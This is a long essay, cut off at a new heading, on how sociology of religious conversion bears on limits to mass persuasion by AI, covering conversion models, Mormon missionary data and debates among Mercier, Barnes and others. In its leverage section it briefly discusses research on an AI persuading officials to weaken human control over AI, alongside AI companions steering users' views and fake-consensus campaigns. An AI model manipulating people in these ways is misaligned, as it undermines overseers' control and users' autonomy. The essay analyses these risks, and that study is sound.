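# What the sociology of conversion says about limits on mass persuasion by AI

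## What conversion is and how persuasion is measured

The sociology of conversion is the study of how people come to adopt a new view of the world, usually a religious one, and how many of them later give it up. It took its modern form in the 1960s, when American sociologists began spending months with small religious groups and noting who joined. Later researchers asked the same questions about large churches, political movements and online conspiracy communities. Their findings are now relevant to conversational AI, which can hold separate arguments with millions of people at once for very little money. It is an open question whether an AI system that tried to convert a population would face the same obstacles as missionaries.

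Most of the direct evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments by psychologists and political scientists. They measure something quite different from what sociologists do, although both groups speak of "changing minds".

### What counts as conversion

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) assumed that everyone has a more or less orderly picture of the world, and they defined conversion as giving up one such picture for another. By this definition, a Catholic who becomes a communist has converted, but a lukewarm Catholic who starts going to Mass every day after hearing a frightening sermon has not. They complained that Christian writers had made the word unclear by using it for both. Someone who changes their mind about a tax has not converted either.

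In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), the sociologists Snow and Machalek tried to identify what changes in a convert. Snow had spent a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and had noticed that some talked and reasoned differently from the rest. He and Machalek concluded that a convert replaces one "universe of discourse", the whole framework of shared meanings through which a person interprets experience, with another. They insisted that this is "no casual change of attitude, opinion, or belief". One sign of it is that a single cause comes to explain everything. The writer Arthur Koestler, describing how he became a communist in 1931, recalled that there was now "an answer to every question".

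In the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* entry, James T. Richardson notes that "conversion" refers mostly to belief, while students of social movements prefer "recruitment", which refers to taking part. People can take part in a group without believing much, and believers don't always take part.

Lofland and Stark met inactive believers in the group they studied, a small millenarian cult on the American West Coast. A millenarian group expects a sudden and total remaking of the world, and this one expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark called the group the Divine Precepts to protect its members. Stark later identified it as the Unification Church (Pitchford, Bader and Stark, *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*). A Korean missionary, Miss Lee, had brought the doctrine to the United States in 1959. Members typically lived together, paid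 their wages into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

Some people professed the doctrine but did none of this. Core members dismissed several of them as insincere but accepted four others as genuine believers. A definition that required deeds would have excluded those four, so Lofland and Stark distinguished two degrees of conversion. A **verbal convert** sincerely professes the new belief but takes no active part. A **total convert** also shows the belief through deeds, giving time, money or labour to the group.

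Miss Lee's first American followers, five friends and neighbours near a town in the Pacific Northwest, were verbal converts for many months, meaning they agreed with her but carried on with their lives. Then she moved in with a couple among them, a few dozen yards from two of the others. After a period of daily contact, all five became total converts, giving the group everything they had. A German woman who took up the doctrine later, in California, also became a total convert. Members pressed her for about eleven months before she left her private apartment for the communal house. Within two months of moving, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

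### Three limits on a movement's growth

Sociologists have repeatedly described three limits on a movement's growth. The *network limit* is the claim that a movement recruits mainly along personal ties, meaning bonds of affection or trust between a possible recruit and a member, so its reach depends on the ties its members have or can form. The *ceiling* is the largest share of a population that a movement or message can win, regardless of effort. *Attrition* is the loss of members, or the fading of a belief, over time. A persuader might escape one of these limits and not the others. For example, a message that reached everyone on earth without relying on personal ties could still persuade only a few people, and those few could stop believing it within a year.

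### How sociologists gather evidence, and what can go wrong

The oldest method is to join the group, or at least sit in on it. Lofland and Stark drew on observation from inside the Divine Precepts between early 1962 and mid-1963, and on interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and some people who had shown interest but gone no further. An observer can watch a conversion before anyone knows how it will end, which is impossible in a later interview. But people who stay are much easier to observe than people who drift away. Pitchford and colleagues concede that Lofland and Stark had "far too little information on nonconverts", meaning people who had spent a good while around the group but never joined. This gap is serious because even if nearly every convert had a friend in the group, we learn little from that without knowing how many nonconverts did too.

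An observer can also change what happens. A notorious example is *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a Chicago group that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucer. The three men and several paid assistants had joined under false pretences, and the group was so small that they made up a good part of its membership. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) found from newly unsealed archives that one assistant got in by inventing a dream about a luminous man who saved her from a flood. The group's leader took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken, whom members treated as a spiritual authority, announced that his doubts had vanished. The leader then brightened and wrote down a new message, which the book presented as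 evidence that belief had survived disproof.

Most accounts of conversion, though, come from interviews held afterward. Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion* that outsiders rarely record a conversion as it happens. Converts also reinterpret their past, which Snow and Machalek call biographical reconstruction. One couple had thought themselves happily married, but after joining Nichiren Shoshu they came to believe that "many illusions" had been hiding them from each other. Max Heirich suspected that the converts he interviewed exaggerated how sinful they had been beforehand. Converts need not be lying, since they can only describe their past as they see it after converting.

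In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon questions Lofland and Stark's account of conversion, which has seven conditions, beginning with acute and lasting distress, followed by a search for religious answers and a turning point. McKinnon points out that any story has to begin with something going wrong. The converts may really have been unhappier than other people, or they may only have needed a beginning for a story whose ending they already knew, and we can't tell which from the interviews.

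This does not seem to undermine all interview evidence equally.

Converts can revise their memories of past misery much more easily than the name of the friend who brought them to a first meeting. Pitchford and colleagues recommend asking people where they first met the group, whom they already knew in it, and how well. They add that testimonials tend to dwell on the search for truth and pass over friends and relatives. If so, converts' own stories understate the role of personal ties and overstate the role of distress and seeking.

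Membership records avoid the trouble with memory and bring in another. A church typically adds a name at baptism and has little reason to strike it off when the person stops coming. Knowlton (2005), in *How Many Members are There Really*, compared the rolls of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Mormons, with two national censuses:

| Country | Members the church claimed | People who told the census they were Mormon |
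|---|---|---|
| Chile | 520,202 (end of 2001) | 103,735 (2002, aged 15 and over) |
| Mexico | 846,931 (end of 1999) | 205,229 (2000, aged 5 and over) |

The censuses leave out young children, but in Chile that could explain the whole gap only if four in five members were under fifteen. Changes in record-keeping can also look like growth. According to Religion News Service's *How did Mormons grow so fast* (2012), the church began to include baptised people with no congregation in the figures it gave to an American religious census. Rolls like these are a fair guide to how many people ever joined but a poor guide to how many later left.

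Some researchers deal with the missing non-converts by using matched comparisons. They pair each convert with a person of similar age, schooling and background who did not join, and ask both the same questions. If the people who stayed out report just as much earlier distress, distress cannot explain why the converts joined. But researchers can match people only on things they thought to measure, so a pair may still differ in whatever led one of them to join. The convert's answers may also be shaped by having a conversion story to tell, which the other person lacks.

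Survivorship bias also affects every method, because sociologists seldom study groups that fall apart soon after they form. Stausberg, Wright and Cusack (2020), in *The Demise of Religion*, observe that enthusiastic insiders and curious outsiders often document how religions begin, while scholars know little about how and why they end. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this bias has misled scholars about what happens to groups whose prophecies fail. Of five groups that one influential review had offered as examples of survival, Kelly found that two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify the fate of another. The movements in the literature therefore lasted longer, and probably recruited better, than the typical movement.

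### How a persuasion experiment works

Experimenters avoid many of these problems by setting up the encounter themselves. Suppose 200 people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that their city should close its centre to cars. The experimenters randomly assign about half of them to a conversation with someone who argues for the closure. The rest have a control conversation of the same length about something unrelated, such as gardening. Then everyone rates the statement again.

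In this invented case, both groups start with an average of 50. Afterwards, the people who heard the argument average 59, and the gardeners, who heard no argument, average 52. The effect is 7 percentage points rather than 9, because the gardeners' average rose by 2 points without any persuasion. Random assignment makes this subtraction fair because it spreads stubborn and suggestible people across both groups, along with every other difference, including those no researcher would have thought to match.

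Some researchers report the share of people who agree instead of the average rating. If 40 percent of the control group and 47 percent of the other group end up in favour, that too is an effect of 7 percentage points. (It is also an increase of 17.5 percent, which sounds like more.)

Research teams use different scales, so they often convert their results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD of the ratings on cars is 28 points, an effect of 7 points is 0.25 SD. Another team might use a seven-step scale with an SD of 1.6 steps and find an effect of 0.4 steps, which is also 0.25 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 percent of it.

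An average shift of seven points among a hundred people can mean that everyone moved seven points, or that ten people moved from 20 to 90 and the other ninety stayed where they were. Only those ten look anything like converts, but the average alone doesn't show whether anyone changed that much.

Experiments also have biases. Researchers guarantee exposure to the message and often pay people to stay in a conversation they would otherwise have walked away from. Participants usually give their second rating within minutes, and some guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

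If someone had asked Miss Lee's five followers to rate their belief in the Divine Precepts from 0 to 100 before and after she moved in among them, the ratings might hardly have changed, because all five already professed the doctrine. Yet in between they had handed over their money and time. A person can also go from 50 to 59 in support for closing a street to cars and never think about it again. Sociologists of conversion count people who changed their lives, usually a few dozen of them, over months or years and mostly without a control group. Experimenters measure changes on a rating scale, with a control group and often within the hour. Nobody has worked out how large a change in rating would correspond to a total convert, or whether such changes lead to conversion at all.

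## Three views on whether AI could convert people in large numbers

Most people who debate AI persuasion are cognitive scientists, political scientists and AI researchers. They draw on evolution, advertising and election campaigns more than on field studies of cults, and they seldom use the word "conversion". But they disagree about how much the network limit, the ceiling and attrition matter for AI. Sceptics expect all three to limit AI much as they limited Miss Lee. Others reply with the *labour argument* that these limits came from a shortage of human labour, which AI ends. Still others make the *leverage argument* that counting converts is the wrong way to measure a persuader, because a small shift among many people, or a large one in a few powerful people, can matter more.

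### Why sceptics expect the limits to hold

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Jean Nicod Institute in Paris, has made the fullest case that people are hard to persuade. He argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that we all have mental mechanisms of "open vigilance", which we use to evaluate a claim and its source before accepting it.

He gave the evolutionary reason in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners mostly lost by listening, natural selection would eventually produce a species that didn't listen. Some gazelles, for example, jump on the spot when wild dogs are near. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can take it as a reliable sign that they would lose the chase. A foetus has no reliable way to show its mother how much nourishment it needs.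 Both release large amounts of hormones with opposing effects, and the foetus ends up with a moderate amount of nourishment anyway.

Humans accept far more information from each other than any other ape does. Mercier argues that they can do this safely because they are good at checking information and mostly ignore what they can't check. He thinks ignoring such information causes more trouble today than gullibility does. People who refuse vaccines or believe in a stolen election have heard the accurate version somewhere and rejected it.

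When Wiblin asked whether AI would make public debate worse, Mercier answered, "I don't think we should worry." An AI could flood the internet with articles for one side, but the internet already holds more articles than anyone will read. A propagandist can hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, while getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it is the expensive part. Even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, Mercier guessed that five people would read it, probably people who already had strong views.

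He took personal tailoring more seriously. He said the philosopher Peter Singer would presumably persuade many more readers if he could talk to each one and answer objections his books don't cover. But most people don't have the time. Tailoring also limits how far an argument spreads, since a lot of persuasion happens second-hand and a person can't pass on an argument that works only on them.

Mercier thinks minds do change. Over forty years, many people in Western countries came to view gay marriage more favorably. He credits the family, friends and colleagues who kept discussing it, though he admits that "we don't really know". He also cites an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about transgender rights for 20 minutes, with a small but detectable effect. He finds it "just hard to imagine" how anyone could do this at scale. His doubt is close to the network limit, because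 the conversations that work are mostly with people we already know.

Several colleagues share his doubts. The title of a paper by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier calls fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown", and another paper by Simon and Altay, on AI and elections, is called *Don't Panic (Yet)* (both are on the reading list on MyPodcastData's *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* page). The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. That seems right for ten words, but a person can talk to an AI every evening for a year.

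There may also be little room for a persuader to improve. Persuasion could be more like noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw with a careful child, than like chess, where a strong program beats everyone. History's famous persuaders seldom repeated their success in a different setting, which suggests that it depended a good deal on time and place. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions further than champion debaters did, so the best humans had not reached the limit of the skill, at least in typed conversation.

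Mercier's view of AI has weak points. He says he knows a lot about misinformation but not much about language models, and most of the interview was about things people read, such as articles and books. Skilled liars can also fool careful people. *Book Review*, the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict's review of his book, accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility but rejects the further claim that deception is therefore rare and seldom works.

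His point about attention has held up better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported large effects from AI conversations but identified a "critical bottleneck", because it was unclear whether people outside a survey would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a machine.

Put as premises and a conclusion, the sceptical case runs as follows:

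1. People check what others tell them, and they resist strangers on matters they care about.
2. What does change their minds on such matters is a long exchange of arguments, usually with people they know.
3. No persuader can hold exchanges like that with a whole population, because most people won't give them the time. (Supporters of the labour argument deny this.)
4. Therefore AI will change few minds on matters people care about.

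Mercier's argument is about changing opinions. Conversion is a much larger change, so anyone who accepts the argument should expect AI to convert even fewer people than it persuades.

### The labour argument

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, the AI researcher Beth Barnes accepts much of the sceptical case. She agrees that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate through "short interactions with untrusted parties". She also notes that political canvassing has small effects at best, and that only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

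But she thinks these findings describe brief contact. Many of the propaganda studies she looked at involved only minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably influence a person's views much more, though she concedes that good data are hard to find. She writes that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". An AI that someone talked to every day might therefore influence them more like "an opinionated and charismatic spouse" than like a leaflet.

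Barnes and Mercier agree that long personal conversation can persuade people, but disagree about whether there is time for it. Mercier pictures an AI competing for the little attention that people give to politics, while Barnes pictures one that people already spend hours with for company, tutoring or help with their work, and that can bring up other subjects.

She described three levels of success and gave rough odds for each. An AI reaches a level if it has the stated effect on about half the people who use it.

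| Kind of AI | Effect on the user | Barnes's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Trusts it above all other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Forms an emotional bond over some months, and it shapes their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Relies on it above friends for advice they can't check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

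These are the odds that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI can make long-range strategic plans. Barnes called them "very made-up numbers". They also concern trust and influence, which fall short of conversion.

In the middle of Barnes's three scenarios, set ten years after she wrote, people with money or technical skill use AI to start "weird cults", and about 1 percent of the population has either given money to one or regularly chats with an AI that promotes one. In a country of 300 million, that would be three million people, an extraordinary result for a new religion. But even Barnes, a leading advocate of the labour argument, did not expect most people to be converted in her central scenario.

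Barnes also argues that an AI could overcome attrition without changing someone permanently in one attempt, as long as the person trusts it as a source of advice and comes back before the effect wears off. Believers might even seek this out. In her more pessimistic scenario, people use AI preachers to help them keep their faith. She worries most about a world in which every ideology keeps its members and is passed on accurately, so that groups can no longer reason with each other.

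Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats to train such a system, with participants paid $20 an hour to talk and then report their opinions. She acknowledged that what people report straight after a chat isn't always what they believe, and that people profess some beliefs to show they belong to a group. An AI trained on such reports might become very good at getting people to say they agree without getting any better at changing how they live.

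Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, applied the labour argument to the way beliefs spread. A human movement has to "persuade some people, who persuade others, and so on", whereas an AI could address millions at once. This claim comes close to directly denying the network limit. They also list advantages an AI has in each conversation. It can draft many replies and send the most persuasive. It has "unlimited social stamina", so it can keep talking to people most humans find exhausting. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months between appointments, while an AI can check in as often as works best.

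Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages. An AI has no body, and people judge trustworthiness partly from posture and voice, though voice systems have since weakened this point a little. It also lacks first-hand experience, so its restaurant review is worth less than one from someone who has eaten there. Their last doubt matters most for conversion. People often adopt a belief to fit in with those around them, and they did not know whether anyone feels that pressure in a private chat with a machine. If converts join largely because the people around them already believe, an AI's patience may not make up for the lack of such a group.

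The vigilance Mercier describes may work less well on a machine. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that making conversational AI useful may also give it characteristics that get past our checks, without any lying or intent to deceive. Mercier's gazelles suggest one way this could happen. The dogs can trust the jump as a sign of fitness because an unfit gazelle can't do it. Similarly, when a friend writes six hundred careful words in answer to a worry, the effort is a fair sign that they care. An AI can write the same to anyone with almost no effort, so a long, careful reply is no longer good evidence of care. Readers may still respond to it out of habit, though they could also learn to discount it.

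People might even distrust what AI tells them too much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Barnes's essay and adds the opposite risk, that people who fear manipulation will stubbornly refuse to take true and important ideas from AI seriously. Mercier would find that plausible. An AI could convert fewer people in such a population than a missionary could.

The labour argument then looks like this:

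1. Weeks or months of conversation with a trusted partner can change what a person believes.
2. Human persuaders reach few people this way because they run short of time, money and patience.
3. An AI has no such shortage.
4. People will spend those hours with an AI, and will trust it on questions of belief as they would trust a friend. (Sceptics deny this.)
5. Therefore an AI could win over large numbers directly, without waiting for each convert to recruit the next.

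The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which requires both hours of conversation and trust. The hours are easier to establish, since hundreds of millions of people already converse with general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Trust is harder to establish because someone can rely on an AI for tax advice and still dismiss its views on God.

### The leverage argument

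Sceptics and supporters of the labour argument both ask how many people an AI could win over. According to the leverage argument, that number may not matter much, for two separate reasons.

One reason is that persuasion gets much of its power from coordination. Once enough people in a community accept a norm, they enforce it on each other and teach it to newcomers, and those who privately disagree usually go along. So a persuader doesn't have to convert everybody, and may only need to change what people think their neighbours believe. Burtell and Woodside point out that people are bad at estimating how common an opinion is, and that governments already exploit this by paying for floods of supportive posts. AI could supply large numbers of fake supporters far more cheaply. Since people tend to conform to what they take to be the general view, making an opinion look widely held could help it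 become so.

Small, sincere shifts can also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a close election can go to whichever campaign moves opinion more. A shift of a few points on one question might change the government without converting anyone. Barnes imagines companies that face unwelcome regulation using companion chatbots to make users feel that the law would hurt a friend. The users' sympathy might then help defeat the bill.

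The other reason is that a few people sometimes hold most of the power. Rasputin did not need a mass following to gain great influence in imperial Russia, because the tsar and tsarina believed that he could help their haemophiliac son. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) studies the modern equivalent, in which an AI persuades people in key positions to make decisions that weaken human control over AI. The AI might not need to be remarkably eloquent. A contributor to the online discussion *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* argued that AI systems would gain much of their influence by being visibly useful to decision-makers in many fields and by controlling the information that reaches them.

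Winning a few people is not always easier than winning many, though, because a movement can take whoever is receptive. Suppose that one person in a hundred would give in to a certain AI after a month of conversation. A cult could approach a million people and gain ten thousand recruits, but someone who needed one particular official would fail 99 times in 100. If any of a hundred officials would do, the chance that at least one gives in rises to about 63 percent, assuming that each decides independently. So the danger depends on how many people have the power the persuader needs, and on whether their colleagues would notice, as Rasputin's enemies did before they murdered him.

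Coordination has a difficulty of its own. Verbal converts, who profess a belief but do nothing for it, may be enough to win a vote, which costs the voter almost nothing, but a plan that needs people to give up their savings or risk prison needs total converts. The leverage argument is therefore stronger for some outcomes than for others:

1. The power of persuasion lies in what people then do, whether together or from positions of authority.
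2. A small shift in many people, or a large one in a few, can sometimes change what a whole society does.
3. An AI could cause shifts of either kind without converting large numbers. (A sceptic would deny this for officials, who are vigilant too, and for any action that costs people a lot.)
4. Therefore a low ceiling on mass conversion would not make persuasive AI safe.

Someone can accept both this and the labour argument, as Burtell and Woodside seem to. A sceptic about mass conversion can also accept this, since Mercier's case doesn't rule out small effects deciding close elections.

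### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could in principle settle.

1. Ties: why does it help to have a friend in the movement? If the friend mainly supplies hours of patient conversation, an AI could take over the job. If people convert because they want to belong among particular human beings, it would have to introduce them to some.
2. Yield: why do so few of the people whom missionaries approach end up joining? Clumsy or hurried persuasion would leave a better persuader plenty of room to improve. But perhaps few people want a new picture of the world in the first place. Mercier explains the market for useless medical treatments in this way, by what patients want more than by what sellers push, and if religion is similar then eloquence will mostly decide which group the seekers join.
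3. Attrition: can an AI keep renewing a belief before it fades? Barnes thinks it might, but that requires people to keep coming back, and former members of cults were once daily visitors too. Much of the existing research can't answer this. Wardle (2026) finds that studies of AI against false beliefs have mostly measured short-term changes of attitude.
4. Exposure: will people who open a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet let it talk to them about how to live? Rival persuaders matter here too. If every party, church and company has an equally good AI, each may cancel much of what the others achieve.
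5. Numbers needed: how many people, and of what kind, would an AI have to win for the result to matter? Barnes's 1 percent would be a failure for someone who wanted to convert a country. It could be far more than enough for someone who wanted a few hundred people willing to break the law.

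## Whether people convert through personal ties or through arguments

Lofland and Stark watched people commit themselves to the Divine Precepts while they still doubted its doctrine. They concluded that the last step of conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". If they were right, a persuader with excellent arguments but no personal ties to the audience would win few converts. Later researchers tested this idea on Buddhists, Mormons, believers in flying saucers and others. It has held up better than the rest of Lofland and Stark's theory, although the evidence for it is less direct than people generally believe.

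### Seven conditions and one convert

Lofland and Stark pictured conversion as a funnel. The group hoped to convert all of America, so the funnel began with every American, and each of seven conditions reduced the number who could become members. They thought a person would become a total convert if, and only if, they met all seven. The order could vary a little, since a friendship might exist for years before it had any bearing on religion.

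A convert they called Lester, who joined at 25, shows how the first six worked.

1. The person feels a lasting and acute tension between life as it is and life as they want it. Lester believed that he was destined to revive the church single-handed, and his fellow students and teachers at a Lutheran seminary had opposed him. He was also gay and could neither accept this nor explain it to himself.
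2. They see their problems in religious terms. Someone else might have gone to a psychiatrist or taken up radical politics, but Lester had long had visions and looked to the spirit world for answers. (One former soldier never settled the question, and alternated between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward.)
3. They become a religious seeker. After the seminary, Lester tried campus religious groups and then organised Spiritualism, where he found people too little interested in the larger theological questions.
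4. They meet the group at a turning point. Lester had left the seminary and was losing interest in his graduate work in linguistics.
5. They form a bond with a member. Lester became strongly attached to Miss Lee, the middle-aged missionary.
6. They have no close ties outside the group, or none that get in the way. Many people in local religious circles knew and liked Lester, but he had no close friend among them, and he got on badly with his parents. Nobody was near enough to object.
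7. They spend time with total converts every day. Lofland and Stark illustrate this condition with Miss Lee's first followers, who began to work for the group only after she moved in among them.

Arguments did matter to Lester. For some weeks after he entrusted his life to Miss Lee, he went on finding faults in the doctrine. She kept answering his questions, and he told an observer, "I am beginning to close the holes I have found in it." But he had committed himself before she answered them, so he presumably wanted her answers to be good.

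A newly married university student left the group because of his wife, although he still thought its message was probably true. He had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and had begun to accept the doctrine, but his wife tried to believe it and could not. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was leaving. It took him months to stop believing.

A convert's bond with a member could be old or very new. Among the first American converts, Bertha was a friend of Minnie Mae and Alice, Merwin was Alice's husband, and Elmer worked with Merwin. But a young housewife who joined later had first seen Lester, a member, only the night before they spoke. They were at a religious retreat, where he was posing as a seeker to find recruits, as the group usually did. He seemed to her to glow. He took her to the beach and told her that the Messiah was already on earth, and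 she was overjoyed.

Lofland and Stark counted only 21 converts by mid-1963 and had full information about all seven conditions for only 15 of them. Everything they knew about these people fitted the model, but they had built the model from the same people, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They presented it as a starting point for studying other groups and warned that it might not generalise.

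### Tests on other groups

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model's seven conditions against evidence from Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in which Snow had spent a year and a half. They also drew on 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which gave enough detail about how the person came to join.

Snow and Phillips found little support for the conditions about a person's earlier life. Converts recalled about three problems each, but so did many other Americans. In a 1957 national survey, roughly 41 percent of adults reported marital problems and 75 percent reported trouble raising their children. Several converts also said they had recognized their misery only after joining. One had thought himself "a saint before I chanted". Only 22 percent of the sample had seen life in religious terms beforehand, and Snow and Phillips used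 the same figure to estimate how many had been seekers. Most converts could point to a divorce, a lost job or something similar in their past, but they seldom called it a turning point. They usually used that phrase for a moment inside the movement, such as a convention in San Diego.

Conversion also did not require a lack of outside ties. The movement taught converts to blame themselves for their quarrels, so they often got along better at home and at work. It also urged them to keep up their friendships with outsiders, all of whom were possible recruits.

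The evidence supported the other two conditions. Friends had recruited 58 percent of the sample, relatives 24 percent, and strangers on the street the remaining 18 percent. The street recruits Snow met seemed to convert only after making friends in the group. A "Junior Group Leader", usually the person who had recruited them, then phoned and visited each newcomer, helped with the chanting and took them out to find more recruits.

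Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten groups, including the Unification Church and Nichiren Shoshu, using every case study they knew of that covered all seven conditions.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu, according to Snow and Phillips | Groups that clearly fit, of the ten in Greil and Rudy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tension | Often reported, sometimes discovered after joining | 7 |
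| Religious view of problems | 22% | 6 |
| Religious seeking | About 22% | 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mention a possible one | 5 |
| Bond with a member | 82% recruited by a friend or relative | 8 |
| Weak outside ties | Not needed | 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | 9 |

Greil and Rudy concluded that only bonds and intensive interaction seemed indispensable to conversion. The counts alone don't justify this, since eight groups is hardly different from seven. They rejected tension mainly because the evidence for it was converts' memories of their feelings. They also had a better test, Max Heirich's matched comparison, which found that Catholic Pentecostals had been no more troubled than similar people who had not joined.

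Seeking and weak outside ties mattered mostly in groups that outsiders regarded as deviant and that expected recruits to give up their old lives. This makes sense, because a family is more likely to object to a relative joining a commune than to one attending an evening of chanting. Greil and Rudy also cite Marc Galanter's study of Unification Church workshops, which is valuable because it included people who considered joining and decided not to. Those who declined had more outside ties than those who joined.

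Two of the ten groups seemed to recruit without personal ties: the Mormons, in a 1972 interview study, and a flying-saucer cult whose structure discouraged close friendships. Greil and Rudy doubt that either case was conversion, because the interviewers had no evidence that the new Mormons had changed their outlook, and the saucer recruits already believed similar things. That may be true, but the saucer cult expected its members to make it the centre of everything they did. Anyone worried about what a movement's members might do will not be much reassured that they half believed before they joined. If researchers don't count people who join without a friend as converts, no evidence could count against the importance of friends.

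### Friends, strangers and Mormon missionaries

Other researchers found the same pattern in very different movements. Marc Sageman found that 83 percent of those who joined the global Salafi jihad did so through a social tie. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton cites Sageman's study among many others and thinks recruitment through social ties is close to a law of social science.

But a figure like 83 percent, or the 82 percent in Nichiren Shoshu, doesn't show that people are more easily persuaded by friends than by strangers. Members may talk to their friends more. If they approached nine friends for every stranger, and both were equally likely to say yes, nine recruits in ten would still be friends. To compare the two, we need to know how many friends and how many strangers the members approached.

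*Networks of Faith*, a 1980 article by Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, reported how often Mormon missionaries succeeded. According to *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014), a blog post, they succeeded 0.1 percent of the time when they went door to door and 7 or 8 percent of the time with people a member had referred to them. When members invited friends or relatives to their homes to meet the missionaries, the rate was close to 50 percent. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members did most of the recruiting. The church's official magazine told members to make friends first, say little or nothing about religion, and mention being a Mormon only later.

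Selection may explain part of the 500-fold difference in success between missionary meetings in a friend's home and door-to-door calls. People who meet missionaries at a friend's home have known a Mormon for some time and have agreed to the meeting, unlike most people who answer a missionary's knock. Members also choose whom to invite, and they probably leave out anyone likely to take offence.

Suppose a member has 40 friends outside the church, gauges their interest over several years, and finds two who are willing to meet the missionaries. If one of them joins, the success rate is 50 percent among those who met the missionaries, but 2.5 percent among all the friends. That would still be 25 times the doorstep rate, but it would have taken years of friendship, and a missionary who spent that long with each household might also do better than one in a thousand. So the Mormon figures are consistent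 with a large effect of friendship, but much of the gap could come from who gets invited and how much time is spent with them.

### Lessons with a church member in the room

Poulsen (2026), in *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, avoided part of this problem by comparing the same missionaries with themselves from week to week. Poulsen is an economist who once served in the Mormon church's Brazil Santa Maria Mission. Every missionary there received reports of what each pair had done each week, and he analysed the reports for 2011, which cover 233 missionaries in about 90 areas.

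In an average week, a pair of missionaries taught five lessons with a local church member present and 15 without one. They found eight new people who agreed to a second visit, and they baptised 0.22 people, or about one every four or five weeks. Missionaries disagreed about what led to a baptism. Some believed in the "golden investigator", a person who is ready for the message, and thought their main task was to meet enough people to find one. Others thought the process mattered more, especially helping people get to know the congregation.

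Poulsen ran a regression that controlled for the area, the week of the year, the individual missionaries, and everything else they recorded in that week and the five before it. In effect, he asked what happened when the same pair in the same place taught one more lesson than usual.

| One extra lesson | Extra baptisms the following week | Extra people at church the same week |
|---|---|---|
| With a member present | 0.0158 | 0.111 |
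| Without a member | 0.0086 | 0.043 |

A hundred extra lessons with a member present were associated with about 1.6 more baptisms, compared with 0.9 for a hundred lessons without a member. Approaching more strangers was not associated with more baptisms, even 11 weeks later, and neither was finding more people willing to be taught. This is evidence against the idea that missionaries win converts by searching for "golden investigators", people who are already ready to convert, at least in a mission that was already approaching a lot of people.

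More referrals from members did not go with more baptisms either. Poulsen contrasts this with earlier research, which mostly stressed friendships that existed before the missionaries arrived. He infers that forming new ties mattered more in this mission than using old ones. If he is right, a convert need not already have a friend in the movement, because a member they first meet at the lessons can become one within weeks. The network limit would then be looser, since a movement could reach well beyond its members' existing friends if enough members were willing to spend their evenings at lessons.

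The referral result is weaker evidence than it looks. An extra referral led to only about 0.24 extra visits to referred people over two weeks, so many of these introductions may never have had a chance to work. When missionaries did teach a referred person, the member who made the referral seems to have come along, so the lesson counted as one with a member present. By Poulsen's estimates, referrals produced only about 3 percent of such lessons. But the reports don't record whether the other members who attended lessons already knew the person being taught, and in a small town some of them surely did.

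Poulsen also warns that the link between members and baptisms may not be causal, because missionaries might try harder to bring a member along when someone seems close to joining. He tried to address this by using rainfall, which could keep people at home regardless of their interest in religion, but it had no detectable effect on what the missionaries did. He is less worried about false reporting. A missionary might have counted a member who was only in the next room, but a baptism required signatures and often came with photographs.

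Even the lessons without a member involved personal contact as well as argument. Two missionaries sat in someone's home for half an hour or more, prayed with them, and often came back. Who those missionaries were seemed to matter a good deal. Differences between missionaries accounted for 39 percent of the explained variation in baptisms, compared with 18 percent for the area and 16 percent for all the recorded activities. Some of that must be luck, because the model explained only about a quarter of the total variation, and among 233 missionaries a few will have a good year by chance. The rest could be a talent for explaining doctrine or for being liked, and the records aren't enough to distinguish the two.

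### Converts who knew nobody in the movement

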